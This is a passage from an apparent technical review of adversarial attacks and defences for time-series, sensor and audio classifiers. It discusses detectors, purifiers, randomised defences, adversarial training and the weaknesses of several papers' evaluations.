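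The averages cover only the 55 datasets that Kim and colleagues kept because detection there was better than chance, so they make the detector look more useful than it would be across the archive. This selection does little to weaken the case against the detector, because an attacker can evade it with plain FGSM on datasets where detection fails.

The paper is less clear about what "success" means. Its formula calculates the share of series passing the detector that also fool the classifier, but its text counts an attack as successful only if it does both. If a detector stopped 99 of 100 series and the last one fooled the classifier, the success rate would be 100% under the formula but 1% of all 100 under the text's definition.

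The published figures fit the text rather than the formula. Every figure for the Car dataset corresponds to a whole number of the 60 series in its test set, including the 1.67% (1 in 60) for BIM against the fully connected network. For the formula to give that figure, all 60 BIM series would have had to pass the detector, but the detector trained for BIM was 97% accurate on the same dataset and network. The 53% is therefore almost certainly a share of all test series.

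Other rows of the same table seem to be mislabelled. ACSF1 has 100 test series, so its rate cannot be 0.26%, but that figure matches 1 in 391, and Adiac's test set has 391 series. The mislabelling should not affect the averages, but it makes figures for single datasets unsafe to quote. The success rates also include any series that the classifier misclassified before the attack, so the attack itself contributes somewhat less than 53 points.

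TIA is an adaptive attack, since it targets the properties that the detector measures. But it never uses the detector's output, and a white-box attacker could. Let $L(x')$ be the margin loss, which is positive when the classifier is wrong, and let $s(x')$ be the detector's score, positive when it accepts the series. The attacker could then maximise

$$\min\big\{L(x'),\; \lambda\, s(x')\big\},$$

which is positive exactly when the altered series fools both, for any positive weight $\lambda$. The fluctuation statistic has a usable gradient almost everywhere. Sample entropy is based on counts, so its gradient is zero, but the attacker could replace each count with a smooth curve, as with ROCKET's proportion of positive responses. Kim and colleagues did not try this. Their detection rate of 0.62 is therefore probably higher than the detector would manage against a determined attacker.

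### Following a detector's gradient

If a detector is a neural network, an attacker can use its gradient to evade it. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) train a discriminator to tell attacked series from clean ones, freeze it, and add its output to the attack's loss. Each step of the attack then pushes the series both towards a wrong label and towards looking clean to the discriminator.

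To make the discriminator sensitive, they started training with strong perturbations, which are easy to spot, and reduced their size by 20% at a time until the discriminator's accuracy dropped to 0.9 or below. They tested the attack on six UCR datasets and four kinds of network.

They measure an attack's efficiency as one minus the classifier's F1 score on the altered series, and its concealability as one minus the discriminator's F1 score. A model's F1 score is low when it misses many cases or raises many false alarms, so higher values of both measures are better for the attacker.

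| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| An earlier attack that smooths its changes | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Iterative FGSM plus the discriminator's loss | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| The same, combining the losses by a harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

Using the harmonic mean lowers the attack's efficiency by only 0.04, while the discriminator goes from catching most attacks to missing most of them. The earlier attack, which aims for smoothness without using the discriminator, does worse on both measures. This supports the view that TIA would also benefit from using its detector's output.

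The figures somewhat favour the attacker. Sokerin and colleagues chose the best settings and the best iteration of each attack based on its results. Their update rule, as printed, has no clipping, so 40 steps of 0.05 could in principle move a point by 2, far beyond the budget of 0.1 that Kim and colleagues used. They also used the same discriminator to guide and evaluate the attack. This correctly tests that discriminator as a defence, since a white-box attacker would have access to it, but it doesn't show that the altered series would evade a different detector.

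The discriminators had learned only from unmodified attacks. A defender could retrain them on concealed attacks, and the attacker could then follow the new gradient, but the study tested neither step. The method also worked poorly when the underlying attack was SimBA, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. Sokerin and colleagues think SimBA's changes are too irregular for the discriminator to learn from.

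### Evading a detector that the attacker cannot see

Many real attackers would know neither the classifier's parameters nor the detector's. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who sees only the classifier's predictions. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal series and rebuild them well, so a large rebuilding error suggests tampering.

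The attacker never queries the detector but exploits the general knowledge that reconstruction error grows with the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On UWave, a set of hand gestures recorded as 315 time points in three channels, Ding and colleagues found that this size had to stay below about 0.08 to escape detection. That limit allows a change of about 0.003 to each of the 945 values, or about 0.018 to each of 20 values if the rest are left unchanged.

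Concentrating the change on a few values helps only if they influence the classifier much more than the rest. To find such values, the BlackTreeS attack divides the series into regions, changes each one slightly and records how much the prediction shifts. It keeps the most influential regions, splits each into four and repeats the test until it reaches single points. It then estimates the gradient separately at each of these points, changes them, and searches again if the classifier does not yet predict the target label.

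| Attack on UWave (mean of five networks) | Success against the classifier | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (white-box) | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| AutoZOOM (the best earlier black-box attack) | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BlackTreeS | 57.5% | 14.3% |
| BlackTreeS with randomly chosen points | 27.5% | 49.8% |

The table reports success and detection separately, so it gives only bounds on how often an attack both fooled the classifier and evaded detection. BlackTreeS did both on at least 43% of series, even if every detected series had fooled the classifier. AutoZOOM did both on at most about 8% of series, averaged over the five networks. Randomly chosen points did much worse than well-chosen ones, so changing few points is not enough by itself.

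The white-box comparison is weaker because PGD was probably badly tuned. On the convolutional network, PGD succeeded on 58% of series while AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS succeeded on all of them, which is one of the warning signs described earlier. The test set is also small, at 88 series, but on the other two datasets, with 80 test series each, the autoencoder caught only 21% and 22% of BlackTreeS's examples.

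### A speech detector that had faced adaptive attacks

The developers of the defences discussed so far ran no adaptive tests, or none that the later papers report. Yang and colleagues did run one on the speech detector described earlier, which they proposed in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018). They argued that an attack forces a chosen sentence onto the whole recording and disturbs the relation between neighbouring stretches of sound. The detector therefore compares the start of the full transcript with a separate transcript of that part alone. It measures how far the two disagree by the word error rate, which counts the words that would have to change to make them match.

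In the strongest of their own adaptive tests, Yang and colleagues varied how much of the recording the detector transcribed separately. An attacker who prepares for a cut at one half may be caught by a cut at two thirds, but the attacker can prepare for several cuts at once. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on another speech defence, says that the attack by Tramèr and colleagues always succeeds because its loss covers several cut positions. It adds that Tramèr and colleagues, who re-evaluated the detector, judged the original adaptive tests incomplete.

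The idea behind the detector is specific to sequences and sounds reasonable. Its developers tested it against attackers who knew about it, but those attackers were not good enough.

### Detectors that no adaptive attack has tested

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's own detector turns a series into an image called a recurrence plot, whose brightness at $(t, u)$ is the distance between the values at times $t$ and $u$. Adversarial noise appears as small specks, which standard image operations can remove or enlarge. The same operations affect a clean plot much less. The detector summarises the brightness of the original plot and two processed versions in six numbers, and a one-class support vector machine learns their normal range.

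Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's recurrence-plot detector ranked above the 2020 detector against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum. It also worked on all 85 datasets and was 3.65 times as fast on average. They state that the attacker in their tests did not know about the detector, and they leave attackers who do to future work. TIA is the obvious attack to try, because changing five points of a 128-point series affects only about 8% of the recurrence plot, while FGSM usually changes nearly all of it.

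*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) also relies on traces of noise. It looks for unusual frequencies with a Fourier transform, which covers the whole series, and a wavelet transform, which picks up short bursts. The system judges series in batches. It calls a batch fully attacked if either transform flags more than 87% of the series, and clean if the share is below 13%. It then chooses a classifier that has resisted similar attacks on similar data.

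Across six datasets and seven standard attacks, the system correctly identified 40 of 42 attacked batches. Seven of those 40 are weak evidence because they come from BasicMotions, where the system also labelled the clean batch as fully attacked. Both misses involved DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's label.

None of the seven attacks was designed to evade *ReLATE+*, but an attacker may be able to evade it simply by making smaller changes. Under the four attacks with an adjustable budget, the Fourier transform flagged 82% to 84% of series at a budget of 0.1, but only 53% to 58% at 0.01. The wavelet transform flagged 90% to 93% at the larger budget and 43% to 45% at the smaller one. Kocal and colleagues do not report how often such small changes fool the classifiers, so the smaller budget may also fool them less often. Both transforms are linear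 and have exact gradients, so an attacker with full access could instead keep the larger budget and add the two anomaly scores to the loss, as Sokerin and colleagues did with their discriminator.

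## Do randomised, filtered or purified inputs protect a time-series classifier?

A defender can alter every incoming series before classification instead of rejecting suspicious ones. Adding noise, smoothing the series or passing it through a cleaning network is meant to disrupt the attacker's changes while leaving the class recognisable. This defence raises no false alarms, but it may lower accuracy on clean series. The extra step before the classifier may also mask the gradient.

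### Noise and smoothing filters

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, test two of the simplest options, a layer that adds white noise to the series and a Gaussian filter layer that replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbours. They trained five kinds of network with each layer on the 128 UCR datasets, then ran five gradient attacks through the layer.

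Like the moving-average filter, a Gaussian filter cancels opposite changes to neighbouring points but lets through changes that move them all the same way. The attack uses the filter's exact gradient to find the changes that get through, so any protection the filter gives in these tests is probably real.

The strongest attack, called FFT, tries to swap the two highest-ranked classes and adds a penalty on slow changes. These are averages over the five networks:

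| | No defence | White noise | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of PGD | 63.5% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| Success of FFT | 72.4% | 63.6% | 64.7% |
| Mean size of successful PGD changes | 1.07 | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| Mean size of successful FFT changes | 0.61 | 1.06 | 0.69 |

Noise makes PGD less successful, but FFT does as well against noise as PGD does against no defence, with changes of the same average size (L2 norm). An attacker can therefore make up for the noise by using a better attack. Most of the improvement comes from the choice of target class, since SWAP, which is FFT without the frequency penalty, reaches 63.4% against noise.

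Li and colleagues count every misclassified series as a successful attack, including series the network got wrong before the attack. They also give no perturbation budget in their experimental set-up, so their figures are hard to compare with other studies. They conclude that noise protects better than filtering, but its lead under FFT is only about one point. Fresh noise was drawn at each of the attack's 100 steps, and they don't mention averaging over draws (EOT). The lead might disappear with averaging.

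### Random augmentation

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) applies five common data augmentations both in training and at test time. Four are random: adding uniform noise of up to 1 to about three quarters of the points, setting half the points to zero, setting short segments to zero, and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The fifth is a smoothing filter.

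Two defences combine the five changes. Shuffle Defence uses one network and randomly picks one of the changes, or none, each time a series passes through. Average Defence trains six networks, one for each option, and averages their outputs.

One stated aim of Shuffle Defence is to "disrupt the tracking of gradients", which describes gradient masking. Han also offers a proof that augmentation improves robustness. The proof assumes that the attacker computes a change to the input from one random draw and the classifier then uses another. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients under the two draws, the change follows $g_1$ and raises the loss in proportion to $g_2 \cdot g_1$, which is usually smaller than $g_1 \cdot g_1$.

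This shows only that an attack based on a single draw is inefficient. If the draws are independent and the mean gradient is $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g_2 \cdot g_1] = \mu \cdot \mu,$$

which is positive unless $\mu$ is zero. The attacker still makes progress on average, and can make it faster by estimating $\mu$ from many draws. The proof does not show that the adversarial examples have gone.

Han tested the defences on the UCR archive with six white-box attacks, each limited to a change of 0.1 per point. Besides the familiar ones, they include SWAP and GM, an attack that smooths its changes. The results for InceptionTime are:

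| Accuracy (%) | Undefended | Adversarial training | Distillation | Shuffle Defence | Average Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 82.3 | 80.7 | 80.8 | 62.1 | 83.9 |
| FGSM | 48.6 | 57.9 | 48.0 | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 57.7 | 48.3 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 53.8 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| GM | 47.8 | 55.6 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| SWAP | 46.3 | 50.9 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44.6 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 57.2 |

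Average Defence has the highest clean accuracy. It also beats adversarial training under five of the six attacks and takes 29% as long to train. Shuffle Defence loses only 8 points of accuracy under PGD, but it has already lost 20 points on clean data.

Average Defence's lead over adversarial training is uncertain. It is 2.1 points ahead under PGD but 3.4 points behind under BIM, even though the two attacks are almost the same here. Both take 1,000 steps of 0.0005, and PGD starts within 0.001 of the original series. Using the lowest figure for each defence, Average Defence leads by 54.3% to 50.9%. The comparison is also between six networks and one, so part of the gain may come from using an ensemble rather than from augmentation.

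### Was the attack lost in the randomness?

The results do not show the clearest signs of gradient masking. For example, FGSM never beats PGD in the table. This does not rule out masking, as Popovic and colleagues show with a noisy image defence that passed the usual checks.

PGD's many small steps average out some of the randomness, but they do not restore the attack's full strength. In the earlier masking example, a single draw gave the right sign 54% of the time and the wrong sign 46%, so a point's net movement in the right direction was 8% of the total distance it moved. After 1,000 steps of 0.0005, it would have moved about 0.04, or 40% of the 0.1 budget. An attack like Han's can therefore find the right direction and still leave much of the budget unused. With 100 draws per step, the sign would be right 84% of the time, and the point would use the full budget after about 300 steps.

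This concern is greater for Shuffle Defence. On ResNet18, the other network in the study, its accuracy was 55.3% under BIM and 48.1% under PGD, while the two figures differed by at most 0.3 points for every other defence and for the undefended network. A gap of 7 points between two nearly identical attacks suggests that the outcome depended on the random draws. Average Defence scored 66.7% under BIM and 66.8% under PGD. Its apparent robustness is more likely to be partly real, because two of its six networks, the plain one and the one with the smoothing filter, give exact gradients that an attack on the average can use.

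The attacks may also have been weak against every model. In the 2019 UCR experiments, BIM lowered ResNet's accuracy by 13.7 points more than FGSM did. Han's 1,000-step PGD lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points more than FGSM on the undefended InceptionTime and 0.5 points more on the undefended ResNet18. If PGD got stuck, all the accuracies are too high. The small gaps could also be harmless, because some datasets in the archive are not normalised, and where the values are large, a change of 0.1 may be too small for any attack to succeed.

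### Reading the distillation results

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, raised InceptionTime's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 44.6% to 57.1%. Under PGD, accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 45.7%. Both attacks had the same perturbation limit of 0.1, so for at least 11.4% of the series, PGD must have found adversarial examples that Carlini-Wagner missed. The 57.1% therefore overstates the network's robustness, and most of the 12.5-point gain is due to Carlini-Wagner failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

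The pattern is the reverse of the best-known results on distilled image networks, where Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image and simpler attacks failed, so the usual explanation, a saturated softmax, doesn't fit well. GM, SWAP and Carlini-Wagner all became 10 to 13 points less effective on the distilled network. Distillation enlarges the class scores, which may have weakened attacks tuned to a particular scale. SWAP, for instance, aims for a gap of 0.02 between the top two scores, and the Carlini-Wagner attack balances two terms with a fixed weight.

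On ResNet18, by contrast, distillation lowered accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 46.0% and under Carlini-Wagner from 48.9% to 45.6%. Whatever weakened the attack on InceptionTime was therefore not a general property of distilled time-series networks. The results give no good evidence that distillation protects either model, but they can't prove gradient masking without the networks' gradients or score ranges.

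### The test that would settle it

Han reports no attack that averages over random draws and leaves black-box attacks to future work. A convincing test of Average Defence would first define the defence's prediction, such as the label with the highest mean probability over 100 draws. The attacker would then run PGD with a margin loss on the ensemble's averaged output, using 1, 10 and 100 draws per step, and keep increasing the draws and steps until accuracy stopped falling. A label-only attack and a transfer attack from the ensemble's plain network would check for adversarial examples that PGD misses.

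Two controls would help to explain the result: an ensemble of six ordinary networks that differ only in their starting weights, and Han's six trained networks with the random changes switched off at test time. If averaging brought accuracy down to about the undefended 44%, randomness had been keeping the attack from finding adversarial examples. If accuracy stayed near 54% but the ordinary ensemble did equally well, the gain would be real but augmentation would not be its cause. The time-series networks and datasets are small, so the computation should be manageable, at least on a sample of the archive.

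### A purifier for occupancy sensors

A purifier tries to restore the original series instead of disturbing the altered one. *ADS Guard* (Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun, 2026) describes a purifier for systems that use temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and light readings to infer whether a room is occupied. An attacker might alter these readings to hide an intruder or make a building heat empty rooms.

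Their purifier is an autoencoder made of LSTM layers. An encoder $E$ compresses a window of 20 readings from each sensor into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the window as $\hat{X}$. Training minimises

$$\text{mean}\,(X - \hat{X})^2 + \lambda\,\lVert E(X) - E(X_{\text{adv}})\rVert^2,$$

where $X_{\text{adv}}$ is an FGSM example made against a separate LSTM classifier. The first term makes the purifier reproduce clean windows. The second pushes a clean window and its altered version towards the same 32 numbers, so that the decoder will rebuild the same series from both. Chaudhari and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$. The same purifier then serves any classifier for that dataset without retraining it.

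They tested it with five classifiers on three datasets: UCI and Room, where the classifier decides whether a room is occupied, and Building59, which has three levels of occupancy. The budget was 0.3 standard deviations on the first two and 0.2 on the third. Unlike Han, they also ran an adaptive attack that computes gradients through the purifier and classifier together. The purifier is an ordinary neural network, so this needs no approximate gradient. Averaging their figures over the five classifiers gives:

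| Accuracy under PGD | No purifier | With purifier, attack ignores it | With purifier, attack goes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 75.4% | 87.4% | 84.3% |
| Room | 88.2% | 95.3% | 88.6% |
| Building59 | 34.5% | 50.0% | 36.1% |

On Room and Building59, the adaptive attack removes almost all of the purifier's benefit. Only on UCI does most of it remain.

On UCI, some accuracies rose under the adaptive attack. The GRU classifier's accuracy rose from 79.04% to 82.46% under FGSM and from 79.99% to 80.15% under PGD. For the convolutional network and the Transformer, accuracy rose only under FGSM, from 85.40% to 85.92% and from 91.02% to 93.25% respectively.

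Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the increases to the "non-convex optimization landscape" of the combined system and rightly warn against reading them as improved robustness. Non-convexity can make an optimiser fail, so their explanation describes a failed attack. An attacker who knows about the purifier can reuse the series made without regard to it, and those series left the GRU with 79.04% accuracy. The GRU's robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 79.04%, and the 82.46% shows only that one FGSM step through the purifier went in a poor direction.

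The standard PGD attack took only five steps. The study also mentions a 20-step version but doesn't make clear how many steps the adaptive attack took. A stronger test would use more steps and several random starts. Until someone runs one, the 84.3% on UCI is a weak upper bound.

Accuracy is also a misleading measure on these datasets, because most windows come from empty rooms. The study doesn't state the share of occupied windows in its test sets, but its other figures imply it. If a share $\pi$ is occupied, and the classifier has precision $P$ and recall $R$, its error rate is

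$$\pi\left[(1-R) + R\left(\tfrac{1}{P} - 1\right)\right].$$

The LSTM's clean results then give $\pi \approx 0.21$ for UCI and $\pi \approx 0.07$ for Room. A classifier that always answered "empty" would be right about 79% of the time on UCI and 93% on Room, and no attack could change its answer. The GRU's 79.04% is no better than the 79% from always answering "empty". On Room, all ten accuracies under the adaptive attacks are below the 93% baseline, ranging from 87.6% to 92.2%.

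For the LSTM on UCI, accuracy hides a drop in recall. Under FGSM with the purifier, its accuracy was 90.5%, higher than the 88.5% on clean data. But its recall, the share of occupied windows it recognised, fell from 75% to 61%, which is a loss for a system meant to notice intruders. Chaudhari and colleagues give no recall figures for the adaptive attack.

They also conclude that the purifier is about as robust as adversarial training, but that comparison uses the attack that ignores the purifier. If the purifier's results under the adaptive attack are used instead, adversarial training is ahead for all five classifiers on all three datasets. On Building59, adversarial training averages 49.6% and the purifier 36.1%. Five-step PGD may also overstate the robustness of adversarial training, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

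### Diffusion purifiers

A stronger purifier might use a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in many small steps. The defender first adds noise to the series $x$:

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,z,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a$ is slightly below 1. The model then removes the noise step by step, ideally returning a clean series without the attacker's changes.

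If $a = 0.96$, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and an attacker's change of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.098. The noise hides this change at any single point. But for the earlier linear classifier, which weights 150 points equally, the attacker's changes shift the score by $150 \times 0.098 = 14.7$ units, while the noise typically shifts it by only $\sqrt{150} \times 0.2 \approx 2.4$. The noise alone would not protect this classifier, so the denoising has to remove the attack. Adding more noise hides more of the attack but also destroys more of the signal.

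*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced this kind of purifier, DiffPure, for images. Wu, Wang and colleagues adapted it to recordings of single spoken commands as AudioPure in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023). AudioPure cleans the sound wave, which they found more effective than cleaning a spectrogram. They report robust accuracy up to 20 points higher than that of existing methods.

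Wu and colleagues' tests are much more thorough than those of the filters. Calculating a gradient through many denoising steps ordinarily means storing every intermediate result, which can use up the available memory. They used the adjoint method, which avoids storing them all by solving a second equation to obtain the gradient. They also ran EOT and black-box attacks.

DiffPure also used the adjoint method, and other work on image purifiers gives reason for caution. *DiffAttack* (2023) splits the denoising into segments to save memory and adds a loss at intermediate steps to disrupt the reconstruction there too. It reports significantly better results than other leading attacks on diffusion purifiers, especially at large budgets. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also re-examines image purifiers under white-box attack. AudioPure has the same general structure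 as these purifiers, so the newer attacks are an obvious next test for it.

AudioPure has since become a baseline for other audio work. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) applies it to systems that check a speaker's identity, and separates the effect of adding noise from that of removing it. A 50-step attack raised the unprotected system's error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%, but these figures don't measure how well AudioPure withstands an attacker who computes gradients through it.

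*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) says that work on diffusion purification of audio has mostly concerned speech recognition. It proposes a purifier for fake-speech detectors that adjusts its strength to each input. For sensor data, *INTARG* (2026) cites a diffusion purifier used to classify power-system events under real-time constraints. Nobody except the developers seems to have published an attack through a diffusion purifier for sensor or radio data, so the evidence for these purifiers still comes mainly from their developers' own tests.

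### Altering the scores instead

A defender can also leave the input unchanged and alter the output the attacker sees. A score-based attack such as random search keeps a change only if it shrinks the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (Liu and Luo, 2024) proposes reporting false margins, so that a change that shrinks the true margin appears not to.

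They divide the range of margins into intervals of length $t$. If $l$ is the true margin and $m$ is the midpoint of its interval, the defence adjusts the scores so that the reported margin is close to

$$l' = m - \alpha(l - m).$$

With $t = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$, a true margin of 0.62 falls in the interval with midpoint 0.625 and appears as 0.63. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 0.61, it appears as 0.64, so the attacker discards a useful change. The predicted label stays the same, and the overall trend is still correct because lower intervals have lower reported margins.

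Liu and Luo tested this defence with InceptionTime on four UCR datasets, against their own random-search attack. It stopped 91.24% of otherwise successful attacks on the OSU Leaf dataset at a budget of 0.05, but only 24.17% on UWaveGestureLibraryAll at 0.15. At the larger budget, the first random change often fools the classifier, so the attack succeeds before false scores can misdirect the search.

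They did not test white-box or label-only attacks, and the design does not defend against either because it leaves the classifier's true robustness unchanged. A white-box attacker can use the network's true scores, and a label-only attacker sees the same labels as before.

Score-based attackers can adapt as well. The defence closely follows Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, who proposed the idea for image classifiers. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula becomes

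$$l' = 2m - l = 2\lfloor l/t \rfloor t + t - l,$$

which is the same as the linear version of the image defence. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, break that version with a simple trick. When the attack stops making progress, it starts accepting changes that *raise* the reported margin, and it switches back when that stops working. Within an interval, a rising reported margin means a falling true one.

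This reduced the accuracy of RegNet-Y, an image network, from 79.9% to 17.5%. Liu and Luo apply the formula to probabilities rather than raw scores, so these figures may not hold for their method. But the weakness comes from the formula, so it should affect time series too.

Fu and colleagues propose a replacement defence in which the reported margin switches irregularly between rising and falling, so an attacker cannot rely on either direction. The lowest accuracy with this defence on RegNet-Y was 66.3%, under an attack that sometimes accepts worse changes. That attack was weak even against the undefended network, which kept 61.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the ordinary version. A better-tuned attack might therefore do much more damage to the new defence, and a label-only attack can bypass it because it does not use the margin.

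## Do adversarial training and certified methods hold up better?

Adversarial training changes how the network learns and does not preprocess its input. During training, an attack alters each series, and the network learns to label the altered version correctly. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with an exact gradient. A certified method goes further and proves that no change to the series within some distance alters the label.

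Adversarial training and certified methods have a better record on images than the defences covered so far. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for adversarial training with PGD, and an attack cannot refute a certified guarantee if its proof is correct. There is less evidence for time series, and some of the published proofs have problems.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for network weights $w$ that keep the loss $J$ low even on the worst permitted version of each training series:

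$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{|\delta_t|\le\varepsilon}\; J(x_i+\delta,\; y_i;\; w)$$

The defender chooses weights to minimise the highest loss the attacker can cause, which is the inner maximum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution. For each batch of series, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered series, keeping the original labels. With ten PGD steps, each weight update needs eleven gradient computations instead of one.

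The two linear classifiers used earlier to explain masking show the effect. Both have a margin of 150 and a loss of almost zero, so ordinary training does not favour either. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst permitted change raises the loss to about 50 for the classifier with the larger weights, while the other's loss stays almost at zero. Adversarial training therefore favours the smaller weights.

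Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training can find adversarial examples. PGD finds none for the classifier with the larger weights, so training would have none to learn from. Networks normally start training with small scores and usable gradients, so one trained against PGD from the start is unlikely to develop gradients that make PGD fail.

Adversarial training can lower a network's loss on the altered series by moving the decision boundary farther from the original series or by making the attack miss adversarial examples that still exist. The second is easy with FGSM, which uses the gradient at only one point, and this is how single-step training produced gradient masking in Gomes's image networks. It is much harder with PGD, and Gomes's PGD-trained network was only two points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD.

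A variant called TRADES separates accuracy from stability. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for $x$, TRADES minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,J(x_i, y_i; w) \;+\; \beta \max_{|\delta_t|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean series. The second penalises any change in the probabilities under attack, whatever the true label. It measures this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$. If an attack moves the probabilities from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$, the penalty is 0.23. If it moves them to $(0.2, 0.8)$, which flips the predicted label, the penalty is 1.15. A larger $\beta$ increases robustness and usually lowers clean accuracy.

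### An early benchmark on handwriting

A 2020 benchmark compared both methods on the Character Trajectories dataset, which contains recordings of pen position and pressure as people wrote letters on a tablet. Each series has 206 time points in three channels and represents one of 20 characters. The networks trained on 1,383 series with a perturbation budget of 0.3 standard deviations.

Five attacks then ran at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3: random noise, FGSM with 100 random starts, PGD with 100 steps and 10 random starts, and two black-box attacks. Each PGD step was $2\varepsilon/100$, so 100 steps were just enough to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. This avoids the common mistake of keeping the step size fixed as the budget grows. The attacks also used the true labels instead of the network's predictions.

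The worst attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero, while the networks trained with either method kept much of theirs. The benchmark shows robust accuracy only as curves, but it gives exact figures for clean accuracy:

| Training method | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training | 95.4% |
| TRADES, β = 0.1 | 97.7% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 95.1% |
| TRADES, β = 10 | 88.6% |

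Adversarial training therefore led to 24 fewer correct classifications among the 869 test series. The benchmark also included models with added layers that smooth the network's internal features. These layers slightly reduced both the clean accuracy and the robustness of adversarial training, but slightly improved TRADES.

None of the five attacks was designed for a particular defence. This matters less for adversarial training than for noise or purification, because an adversarially trained network has no extra component to get around. PGD with a margin loss, run separately towards each of the 19 wrong classes, would still have been a stronger test. One of the black-box attacks was also poorly suited to the budget, because it minimises the Euclidean size of the change, while the benchmark discarded any result that moved a single point too far.

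The larger limitation is that the benchmark gives figures for only one dataset, though it reports consistent results on several others. In Han's tests on the UCR archive, where many training sets are much smaller, adversarial training raised InceptionTime's lowest accuracy under attack by about 7 points, a gain that is probably real but modest.

### Training with a different distance

Limiting the change at each time point may be the wrong constraint for adversarial training on some datasets. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found series from different classes in the Chlorine Concentration dataset that are at most 0.3 apart in Euclidean distance. No single point can then differ by more than 0.3, so an attacker allowed to change each point by 0.3 can turn one series into the other. Adversarial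 training with that limit would teach the network the wrong label for the altered series. They also report that training on FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner examples reduced clean accuracy on their datasets. On the handwriting data, accuracy fell by less than three points, so the effect depends on the dataset and the size of the allowed change.

RO-TS is a training method that measures changes by aligning the two series instead. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, keep the min-max objective but replace the fixed budget with a penalty:

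$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta}\; \Big[J(x_i+\delta,\; y_i;\; w) - \lambda\, D(x_i,\; x_i+\delta)\Big]$$

The distance $D$ is a smooth relative of DTW. DTW takes the cost of the single best alignment, while $D$ combines the costs $d_\pi$ of all alignments $\pi$:

$$D(x, x') = -\nu \ln \sum_{\pi} e^{-d_\pi(x, x')/\nu}$$

If there were only two alignments, with costs of 1 and 2, DTW would give 1. $D$ would be 0.69 with $\nu = 1$ and almost exactly 1 with $\nu = 0.1$, so a smaller $\nu$ brings $D$ closer to DTW.

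Calculating $D$ exactly takes time proportional to the square of the series length, and training needs it at every step. RO-TS instead samples some of the alignments (15% in the experiments) and keeps a running average. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the method converges and that the running average approaches the true value. The proof assumes conditions on the loss that deep networks may not meet. It covers how well the optimiser solves the training problem and gives no guarantee about the label of a new series.

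In tests on nine datasets under FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise, RO-TS was in most cases more accurate than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. It also did as well as or better than a version of itself that used Euclidean distance.

RO-TS beats PGD-trained networks under PGD, which is odd because those networks trained against that attack. The PGD training may have gone badly, perhaps because the perturbation budget was large enough to cross class boundaries. Or RO-TS may make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them. A black-box attack and a PGD attack with a margin loss and more steps would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison also lacks an attack that uses the alignment distance, the kind of change RO-TS trains against.

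Robustness to small changes at each point gives little protection against other kinds of change. Belkhouja and Doppa's attack, TSA-STAT, keeps summary statistics such as the mean and standard deviation close to their original values but doesn't limit how far any one point can move. On two datasets of human movement, it usually reached the attacker's chosen label at least 70% of the time, including on adversarially trained networks. Because TSA-STAT can exceed the training budget, these results don't show that adversarial training fails within it.

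### Two defences for electrocardiograms

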